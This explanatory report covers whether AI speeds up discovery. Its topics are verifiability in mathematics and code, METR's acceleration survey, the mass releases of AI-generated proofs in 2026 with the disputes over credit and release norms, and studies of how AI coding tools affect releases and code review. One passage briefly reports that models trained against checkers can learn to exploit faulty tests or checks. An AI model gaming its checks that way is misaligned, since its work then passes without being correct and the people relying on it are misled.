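| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes, once they agree on the statement | Mostly | Partly |
| A check takes seconds | Often | Often | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| The check tracks real quality | Very closely | As well as the tests do | Loosely, since people differ |
| It is easy to rank answers | Not by a pass or fail alone | By the number of tests passed | Yes, by health outcomes |

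The evidence for the law is only suggestive. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, few benchmarks test hard-to-check tasks, and the scarcity of such benchmarks can't show that AI is worse at those tasks.

Andrej Karpathy makes almost the same argument in *Verifiability* (2025). AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. Karpathy's examples are mathematics, code and increasing the time people spend watching videos. The last requires real viewers as well as reasoning, but a website can measure viewing time automatically. On this account, mathematics is ahead because AI can practise it, and not needing a laboratory helps mainly by making practice quick. Philosophy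 should then lag behind because it has no automatic score.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the one weakness of training a model against a checker is that an answer may pass without being correct, for instance because the tests are poor. A model that wrote the faulty version of `largest` would get full marks and learn to write more code like it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, warns that developers can have exact, repeatable checks for web searches and still end up with models that exploit them. It rates the gap between the check and the real goal as small for mathematics. That gives mathematics an advantage over much of software, where tests leave out part of what users want.

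Other fields may catch up as developers build more checkers. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes training models to operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Writing a checker by hand for each task takes a lot of work, so its developers automated the writing. Each checker has to fail on the starting state and pass on a finished example, and a second stage tests whether the checker matches the instruction. This works because the whole task takes place on a computer, whereas checking a claim about cells or patients requires an experiment.

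### Why some checkable fields have not sped up

If these three mechanisms were the whole explanation, every field that needs no laboratory and has results that are easy to check should be speeding up. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked for such changes in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It found that the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. For example, the project behind the data-transfer tool cURL reported 36 flaws in the first half of 2026, compared with 9 in all of 2025. In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but thought it hard to measure. It still counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, including the Navier–Stokes problem.

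METR found no clear acceleration in optimization. It tracked seven long-running efforts, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, improving the chess engine Stockfish and compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Nearly all of this work is done on computers, and most of the results are numbers that anyone can check by running a program. Tasks like these have all of Wei's properties, including that answers can be ranked rather than only marked pass or fail. METR calls the result “somewhat of a puzzle” and offers four possible explanations for why some fields accelerate more than others.

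The most direct rival to the "only reasoning" account is that people have spent more on running AI in some fields, which would make a field's lead depend partly on where people use their models. In April, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing security flaws. Spending doesn't explain every case, though. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had spent a great many tokens (units of text that a model processes) on the language-model speed contest without much result. People also tend to spend money where they can tell whether it worked, so easy checking may itself attract the spending.

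Another possible explanation is that discovery is harder for language models in some fields than in others. This overlaps with Wei's and Karpathy's arguments, since METR lists the cost of training on a task as a possible cause. It conflicts only with the cruder idea that a field will speed up if it needs only reasoning.

The account could still be at least partly right, because AI companies may be finding faster algorithms and keeping them secret. OpenAI, for instance, has reported that improvements made with the help of its GPT-5.6 model raised the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%. But secrecy can't easily explain the lack of change in Stockfish, because a company has little reason to hide a better chess engine. Only one change to Stockfish's main code credits a language model, so perhaps few people have tried using one to improve it.

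METR's remaining candidate explanation is data quality. A field where discoveries are hard to count will look flat even if it's speeding up. METR also notes that fields with a single number to track usually have results that are easy to check, whereas physicists, chemists and biologists mostly rely on one another's judgement. Its comparison therefore covers mathematics and computing but no laboratory science. This doesn't count against the mechanisms themselves, but it makes the lack of a jump in biology's records weaker evidence that biology is lagging.

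Some optimization problems may also have little room left for improvement. The best proven exponent for matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990. The six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024. In Jones's terms, φ may be very low there. Old software, by contrast, probably contained many flaws that nobody had taken the time to look for.

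## What AI has done to mathematical research

METR's August survey of mathematics went out of date within weeks. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems by September 21, a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. Two weeks later OpenAI published the results in bulk.

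### Four thousand problems in one sweep

The October 6 release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas thousands of agents had worked on Navier–Stokes. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a line of the prompt telling the model to present a full solution even if the problem was “open”.

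OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, a version of its public chatbot for heavy users. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. But the average covers only the successes, and the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each family of results cost between $1,000 and $11,000. GPT-6 Astra needed up to about $10,000 for each Erdős conjecture it solved, so the price per result may not have fallen much, though the newer results are more important.

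OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by search alone. Most of the others are general arguments. The release also covers 90 of the 500 problems on a list of the most important in mathematics, although AI systems made that ranking.

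It is harder to say how many of the proofs are correct. OpenAI's announcement says only that it shared Lean versions of “many” of them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* and Leech and colleagues both put the share with Lean versions at 42%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results might have problems. On October 7 the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, and it soon repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. These counts are a minimum, because few people could have read many of the 722 manuscripts by then.

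Lean doesn't check whether the formal statements match the original problems, and four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they do. This is easy to confirm for the best-known result, since its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function involved.

That result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges that narrow further up the strip. OpenAI's 199-page proof excludes zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, together a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below x therefore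 differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^80, this allows an error of around 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would allow around 10^40.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The result was one of the few that didn't come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing, and people edited the paper to make it readable.

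Other proofs in the collection depend on one another. In 1900, David Hilbert asked whether a single procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can. A 62-page paper in the collection extends this result to solutions that are fractions, but it relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either would invalidate this proof too.

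The results affected some mathematicians personally. One result is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which sets limits on how well efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Mowshowitz quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her, and that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked".

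### The Riemann hypothesis and the results around it

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had worked out in about six weeks. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz also notes that a sceptic could say OpenAI's October release contained the 9% of problems that happened to suit its model, but that this is much harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance more often than any other problem as a test of AI.

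Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than as an ordinary paper, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was valid, proved the right statement and made no extra assumptions. Several independent checking programs also accepted it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's argument also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

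The proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do without a mathematician. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that he had seen work in a simpler setting, and that Claude did not “far outpace” him until near the end. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. Masullo says it is far from ready. If it holds up, people would have proved the hypothesis at about this time anyway, and AI would have sped up the proof by much less than the 167-year wait suggests.

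Results on other famous problems came quickly. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about the behaviour of waves. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. The same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, in less than exponential time. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* explains that researchers had assumed this since 1999 and that hundreds of papers rest on it. The new algorithm is unlikely to be useful soon, because its running time can still be enormous.

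In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. They show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. Both proofs have Lean versions, and Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. It shows that a bounded linear operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the standard setting for quantum mechanics, need not map any smaller nonzero closed subspace into itself. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported the result that month.

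### Counting papers and solved problems

*How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR's survey, tried several measures of how much faster the whole field is moving, which a list of famous results can't show. Of these, the number of papers rose most sharply. Mathematicians usually post papers to an online archive, arXiv, before a journal reviews them. New arXiv papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July.

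METR warns against treating this measure as a count of discoveries, because a minor result written up with AI adds as much to it as a settled conjecture. So METR also looked at lists of problems drawn up earlier, which authors can't inflate by writing more papers.

| List | Problems on it | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting sub-questions | 12 | None |
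| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | None |
| Open Problems Project, in computational geometry | 78 | 17 | None |
| Ben Green's open problems (from 2018) | 101 | 15, and half of another | 1, and half of another |

The AI result on Smale's list was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Green's list, which covers number theory and neighbouring fields, is the best for measuring pace, because mathematicians solved its problems at a steady rate of just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, mathematicians and AI systems settled two more problems and half of another. That is faster, but the numbers are so small that a good year without AI could explain the increase. The recent pace on the geometry list was slower than before.

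There are enough Erdős problems to show a trend, and solutions accelerated in 2026, when AI began to account for many of them. However, the dates are unreliable, because METR used the publication year of the paper that Thomas Bloom's website cites for each solution, which Bloom advises against. METR's data also show a rise in 2024 that METR couldn't explain. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects that mistakes remain.

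Several of these findings were out of date within weeks. AI has since solved two Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded a prize for either. Both are also on Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis is part of Hilbert's eighth problem. METR's judgment that mathematics had accelerated “somewhat” fit the data in August but is too cautious for December.

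The clearest reversal concerns the exponent for matrix multiplication, where METR saw no acceleration. The exponent is 3 for the school method, so doubling the size of the matrices takes eight times as many multiplications. At the 2024 record of about 2.371, doubling the size multiplies the work by about 5.2. One of the October results proves that the exponent is at most 2.25, which lowers the factor to about 4.8. This one step lowered the exponent by about 50 times as much as the six improvements since 2010 combined. The long plateau, which had looked like a sign that little room for improvement was left, may only have shown that people had run out of ideas.

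According to Mowshowitz, the gain applies to matrices so large that nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. It will make no noticeable difference to training AI models, which consists largely of multiplying matrices.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis took six weeks and certifying it took a day, but mathematicians have barely begun to understand it. Reading Alpöge's proof at five seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost twelve years. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of the arguments, and James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, noted that nobody else does either. Maynard was delighted to see the hypothesis settled, though AI's part in the proof left him a little dissatisfied. Researchers are now trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow. Alpöge expects others to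 simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon.

In March, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A certificate of correctness doesn't reveal what the new idea was. Experts have begun to work this out for the October result on the zeta function, and have found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had “toyed with” these ideas without putting them together. He said the full proof looked completely different at first glance and called it a far greater shock.

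Earlier releases had raised the related problem of credit. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. The ten results had cost about $2,000 in tokens altogether. Experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

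The Fields medallists' letter of September 11 objected more broadly to companies using open problems as a yardstick for their models. OpenAI replied that the criticism showed that AI companies need to engage thoughtfully with mathematicians, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, and it approached several of them about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which includes Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. Hairer, who had signed the letter, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members take no money and, apart from confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. He also warns that it would be naive to think the labs won't bend the group's words to suit their publicity.

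AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on September 29, a week before OpenAI's release. It argues that a lab that publishes results nobody understands must make sure people come to understand them, and must help pay for that work without directing it.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on October 6 |
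|---|---|
| The model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for each result | Left the model unnamed, gave prompts and summaries for ten results and an average computing time for all |
| A formal proof wherever possible | Published Lean proofs for about 42% |
| A repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was looking into alternatives |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose them | Gave the total it had tried, about 4,000 |
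| Proper citations and readable papers | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Money for human understanding, through existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |

On the last point, OpenAI answered that it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to build tools that scientists can use. AGMAI left it to mathematicians to judge how well the company had followed its advice, and stressed that taking part in the release did not mean it endorsed the results.

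Some mathematicians were more critical of the release. If OpenAI had only wanted to improve its model, they argued, it could have learned more from trying a few dozen problems and making a serious attempt to write readable papers. By trying 4,000 and publishing everything at once, it took the credit that mathematicians earn by answering well-known questions. The papers were also hard to navigate. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

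OpenAI says it moved on to open problems because the existing tests had become too easy for its model. That explains why it tried so many problems, but not why it published the results so quickly. The company was in a difficult position on timing, because AGMAI had also asked labs to release significant results as soon as possible, and mathematicians were rushing to publish their own AI-assisted work before OpenAI could scoop them.

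OpenAI took a different approach for its October 26 results. It described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as shepherds. It put the mathematics online immediately. For the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it asked a group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis to write explanations. It gave a third result, in physics, to a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, which wanted to write its own account first. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI gave up any claim to academic credit, so the credit goes to the people who write the explanations. AGMAI had advised against this approach a day earlier, arguing that a company that chooses who sees a result first creates unequal access and borrows the reputations of the people it picks.

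Conferences face the same shortage of readers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee (2026) says AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The committee therefore limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names, and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The video is meant to test whether the authors understand the work, since a paper is no longer the evidence of understanding that it usually was until recently.

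### What mathematicians gain

Other mathematicians are using the results, and the systems that produced them, to do more of their own work. In April 2026, Thomas Bloom named the unit distance conjecture among the ten most important Erdős problems. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős thought the maximum would grow barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this soon afterwards. TensorFeed reported that Gowers and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin had verified the proof, and that Sawin had improved it within the same week. His version gives arrangements with about n^1.014 such pairs. The improvement is small, but it shows that experts can understand and build on a proof almost immediately when it is short enough to read.

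Mathematicians can also use AI within an ordinary collaboration. In the days before the October release, Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems, using the normal chat window (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). Those papers have human authors who can take responsibility for them. In June, Tao described a future of “big mathematics”, in which large groups of people and machines split up a problem, with people doing the creative parts and AI most of the technical work. Willison (2026) quotes this and says OpenAI's August results reminded him of it.

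It is uncertain how long that division of labour will last. Gowers said that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a year. By Alpöge's account, work on the Riemann proof fit Tao's picture in the first weeks but no longer did by the end, when Claude supplied ideas that left him in awe.

Of the creative steps in mathematics, choosing problems is the one that there is least evidence AI can do. OpenAI's model worked on questions that people had already posed, many of them famous because generations of mathematicians had thought them worth asking. METR similarly says that when labs credit a discovery to a generic prompt, they can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. The economist Joshua Gans says nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, although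 he doubts this will take long.

### A stock of old problems

Mathematicians have accumulated open problems for more than a century, and the first AI system able to solve a good part of them will produce a burst of results even if it never improves again. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 4,000 good open problems and that mathematicians pose 100 new ones each year. A model that can solve 9% of them would solve 360 in its first year. In the second year, only the 100 new problems would be untried, and it would solve 9. The burst would look like a 40-fold acceleration followed by a collapse, though the model's ability had not changed.

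Better models could keep up the rate at which AI solves open problems, and in 2026 they arrived every few months. This can go on for some time, but it ends when the remaining problems are too hard or nobody cares about the answers. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that by the end of the year AI would have solved 99% of current questions, of which there are at least a million, and that people would understand few of the answers. AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November. His 99% forecast therefore looks far too high, even allowing for the many small conjectures that nobody announces, but his prediction about understanding was closer.

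The other possibility is that solved problems make new ones easier to pose and solve, which in Jones's model means a high φ. There are some signs of this. Four other papers in the October release cite the result on the zeta function, and other people released a follow-up within about a week. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and since November mathematicians can delete that condition, which is a large gain but happens only once. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, removes the support for hundreds of results that assumed it. Researchers now have to ask which of those problems have faster algorithms, and this might occupy them for years.

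The result on the zeta function seems to have added relatively few new ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves one new sieve, a technique for counting primes, and describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Work of this kind relies on combinations that people had overlooked, and these may run out. If Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof is right and its ideas are new, mathematicians will have a new tool, but only after somebody extracts it from 17 million lines.

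Lasting growth also needs people who can tell which questions are worth asking. Doctoral students have usually learned this by solving modest open problems, the kind AI now solves for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. The experts who examined the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ended their open letter by asking their field who should see AI results early, how to reward the people who check and explain them, and how to support students.

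## What AI has done to software development

Software has most of the advantages that helped AI in mathematics, including answers that a computer can check in seconds. But a theorem is finished once it is proved, while code still has to go through several steps before it reaches users.

When a banking app shows the wrong date for payments made near midnight, a developer finds and rewrites the faulty lines. She saves the change as a commit, a small bundle of edits with a short description, which anyone on the team can undo. When the fix is ready, she opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the change before it joins the main version of the program. A reviewer reads it, perhaps asks for another test, and merges it. The fix then stays in the project's repository, which holds the code and its history, until the team packages it with other changes as a numbered release, and customers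 benefit only when they install that release.

### From lines of code to releases

The most detailed measurements along this path come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. It combined public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools. The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests the next few lines as a developer types. Supervised agents, which spread in 2025, edit many files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone on a task on a remote computer, then submit a pull request.

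Developers often adopt a tool during a busy period, so comparing their work before and after would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately. They tracked both developers for 30 weeks and attributed the difference in growth to the tool.

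The table shows how much extra output adopters produced at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after they started, once the first burst of experimenting was over. The last column adds up the three effects.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
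| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Developers using supervised agents changed more than eight times as much code but published a fifth more releases. Part of this gap may exist only because agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the line count. But wordiness can't explain why the gain in commits is also several times the gain in releases. Demirer and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting the same work into smaller commits, and found that the average commit had not shrunk.

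They also ran the same analysis on two tools that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed a spike in activity that faded to nothing. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, settled at about 23% more commits. Docker may have caused some of that increase, so 23% probably overstates the method's bias. A bias that large would account for most of the 36% gain from autocomplete, but only a small part of the 109% gain from supervised agents. An earlier set of field experiments found a gain of about 26% from the same kind of autocomplete, which makes the 36% figure easier to trust.

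The percentages are averages over people, and supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% in the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their gains of 100% and 10% average 55%, but their combined commits rise by only about 11%. The total amount of code on GitHub has therefore probably risen by less than the percentages in the table. The rise is still visible in merged pull requests and new repositories, which both grew almost linearly from 2019 to 2024 and then faster from early 2025, with pull requests climbing more steeply.

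The release figures are the least certain. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so that comparison excludes them. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were about 1% and 0%. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because Claude Code's users are more skilled. The 30% total combines an autocomplete figure from people who subscribed in 2022 with agent figures from people who started in 2025, so it assumes that the gains from each tool accumulate.

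Their public data also leave out work in private repositories, so the method found only about a quarter of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, according to internal GitHub records.

### Why the gain shrinks at every stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines two things: the output of the stage before it, and human effort such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding. If the earlier stage suddenly delivers A times as much while people work the same hours, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

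[ w × A^ρ + (1 − w) ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the incoming material and human effort. The weight w measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in incoming material. The exponent ρ (rho) plays the same role as θ in Jones's model. Applying the formula to each stage in turn shows how a gain in lines of code affects files, commits, pull requests, repositories and finally releases.

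Demirer and colleagues estimated σ and w from only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps with typing code but not with later steps. The best fit was σ of about 0.25 and w of about 0.75. The third column below shows the formula's results with those rounded values. The last column shows its prediction if AI could write unlimited code instantly and people did everything else as before.

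| Stage | Measured with autocomplete | Predicted by the model | Predicted with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

So in this model, the autocomplete of 2022 had already brought almost all the increase in releases possible from writing code faster, and unlimited code would have added about a third of a percentage point more.

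Agents did better than the formula predicts from their lines of code alone, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that agents also help at later stages. Supervised agents summarize changes and draft descriptions for reviewers. Autonomous agents open pull requests themselves, which would explain why they raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. Gains at later stages shrink less before release, so a modest tool for reviewing code could be more useful than an excellent tool for writing it.

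An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to −3 on Jones's scale, a much tighter bottleneck than his benchmark of −1. That is surprising because he named software as one of the fields most likely to advance quickly. But the estimate rests on two numbers fitted to five measurements of an old tool, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They also hold human effort at each later stage fixed. A developer who saves two hours of typing can spend them on reviewing, so more of the gain reaches the final output. Jones's ceilings are higher than Amdahl's for the same reason. The estimate is probably best read as the effect of giving a tool to a team that hasn't yet reorganized around it.

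The tools have also improved since. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits was steady through the middle of 2025 and rose sharply after Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 model in November. Autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. The growth seems to come more from better models than from users' practice. The study's data end in March 2026, several model generations ago.

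### More apps, and no more use

Because releases still only measure output, Demirer and colleagues turned to app stores to find out whether people used the new software. App stores record when an app first appeared and how many people rate or install it. The researchers excluded apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung because many come preinstalled on phones.

The number of new apps has risen. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, but recovered to around 60,000 by the middle of 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from roughly 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed little change.

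Use did not rise along with the number of new apps. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up all the ratings or downloads in the first three months after launch. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals stayed about level on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

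These figures rule out a wave of hits. They also weigh against the idea that thousands of niche apps each found a small audience, because those audiences would have added up in the totals. Demirer and colleagues also argue that the new apps aren't better matches for people's tastes, since a well-matched app should attract at least ten users. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether good apps are competing for the same limited attention and the same few places in search results. If attention is the limit, better AI would do little to raise usage.

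Three months is a short time for an app to find its users, and ratings are a rough guide to an app's value to the people who keep it. The stores also leave out a large share of software, such as tools companies build for their own warehouses and programs people have agents write to sort family photos. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which is about customers who make software for themselves, notes that new code can surge while what customers use changes little.

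Demand for software looks stronger when judged by the labour market. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper and better software makes people want more of it, and that employers will need more developers if demand grows faster than productivity. Demirer's and TPRI's findings can both be true if the growth is mostly in software that businesses commission, which doesn't appear in app stores. Neither Demirer's data nor TPRI's argument shows how large that growth is.

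### The queue for review

The best evidence on commercial software comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers track their engineering teams. The records include code, meetings and the tickets where teams log tasks, and cover about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms take different lengths of time to test, approve and buy an AI tool, mostly for reasons unrelated to how fast they are growing. That let Chen and Stratton compare firms that had just adopted a tool with firms that hadn't yet.

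Assistants, the older tools that suggest code, made little difference. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton also counted completed tickets, which teams close once the work is live, and completed "epics", the tickets for whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%, so less than half of the extra code can have turned into extra finished work. The tickets hadn't become bigger either, judging by a statistical model that predicted how long each would take an engineer.

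Work piled up for code reviewers. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers also sent back nearly twice as large a share of pull requests for corrections and wrote 35% more comments on each one, according to the news site Infobae. Firms responded by assigning more people to review, increasing the proportion of employees who review code by 14%.

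A 23% increase in pull requests can cause a 49% increase in delay. In the simplest model of a queue, the delay, meaning the average time a job spends in the queue, is inversely proportional to spare capacity. A team that can review 100 pull requests a week and receives 59 has spare capacity for 41 more. If 23% more arrive, its spare capacity falls to about 27, and the delay grows by about half. The same increase in pull requests would lengthen the delay far more at a team already near its limit. This is only a sketch, because each review at these firms also took more work, and the firms added reviewers.

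*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared merged pull requests from AI agents with those from people. Maintainers merged Copilot's and Codex's requests slightly sooner than people's, perhaps because they were narrower, while the difference for a third agent, Devin, was negligible. But a study like this compares requests in the same queue, so it could miss a slowdown that affects all of them. If agents fill the queue with small, tidy requests, each of these may go through quickly while everything in the project, including people's work, waits longer than before.

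Jellyfish, which supplied the data, offered other explanations when an earlier version of the paper appeared. It said that many firms use AI for low-risk work that customers barely notice, such as fixing old bugs, and that engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough tests. The company also reported that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's later finding about agents. That finding is also harder to interpret because 95% of the firms had adopted agents by the end of the study, leaving few for comparison, and many were still working out how to use them.

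The same thing happens outside companies. Some open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, have reported more low-quality AI submissions that take up their core developers' time, according to Scientific American. The blog post *the final bottleneck* describes how one such project, Pi, responded by automatically closing pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the reviewers but also turns away good work by strangers.

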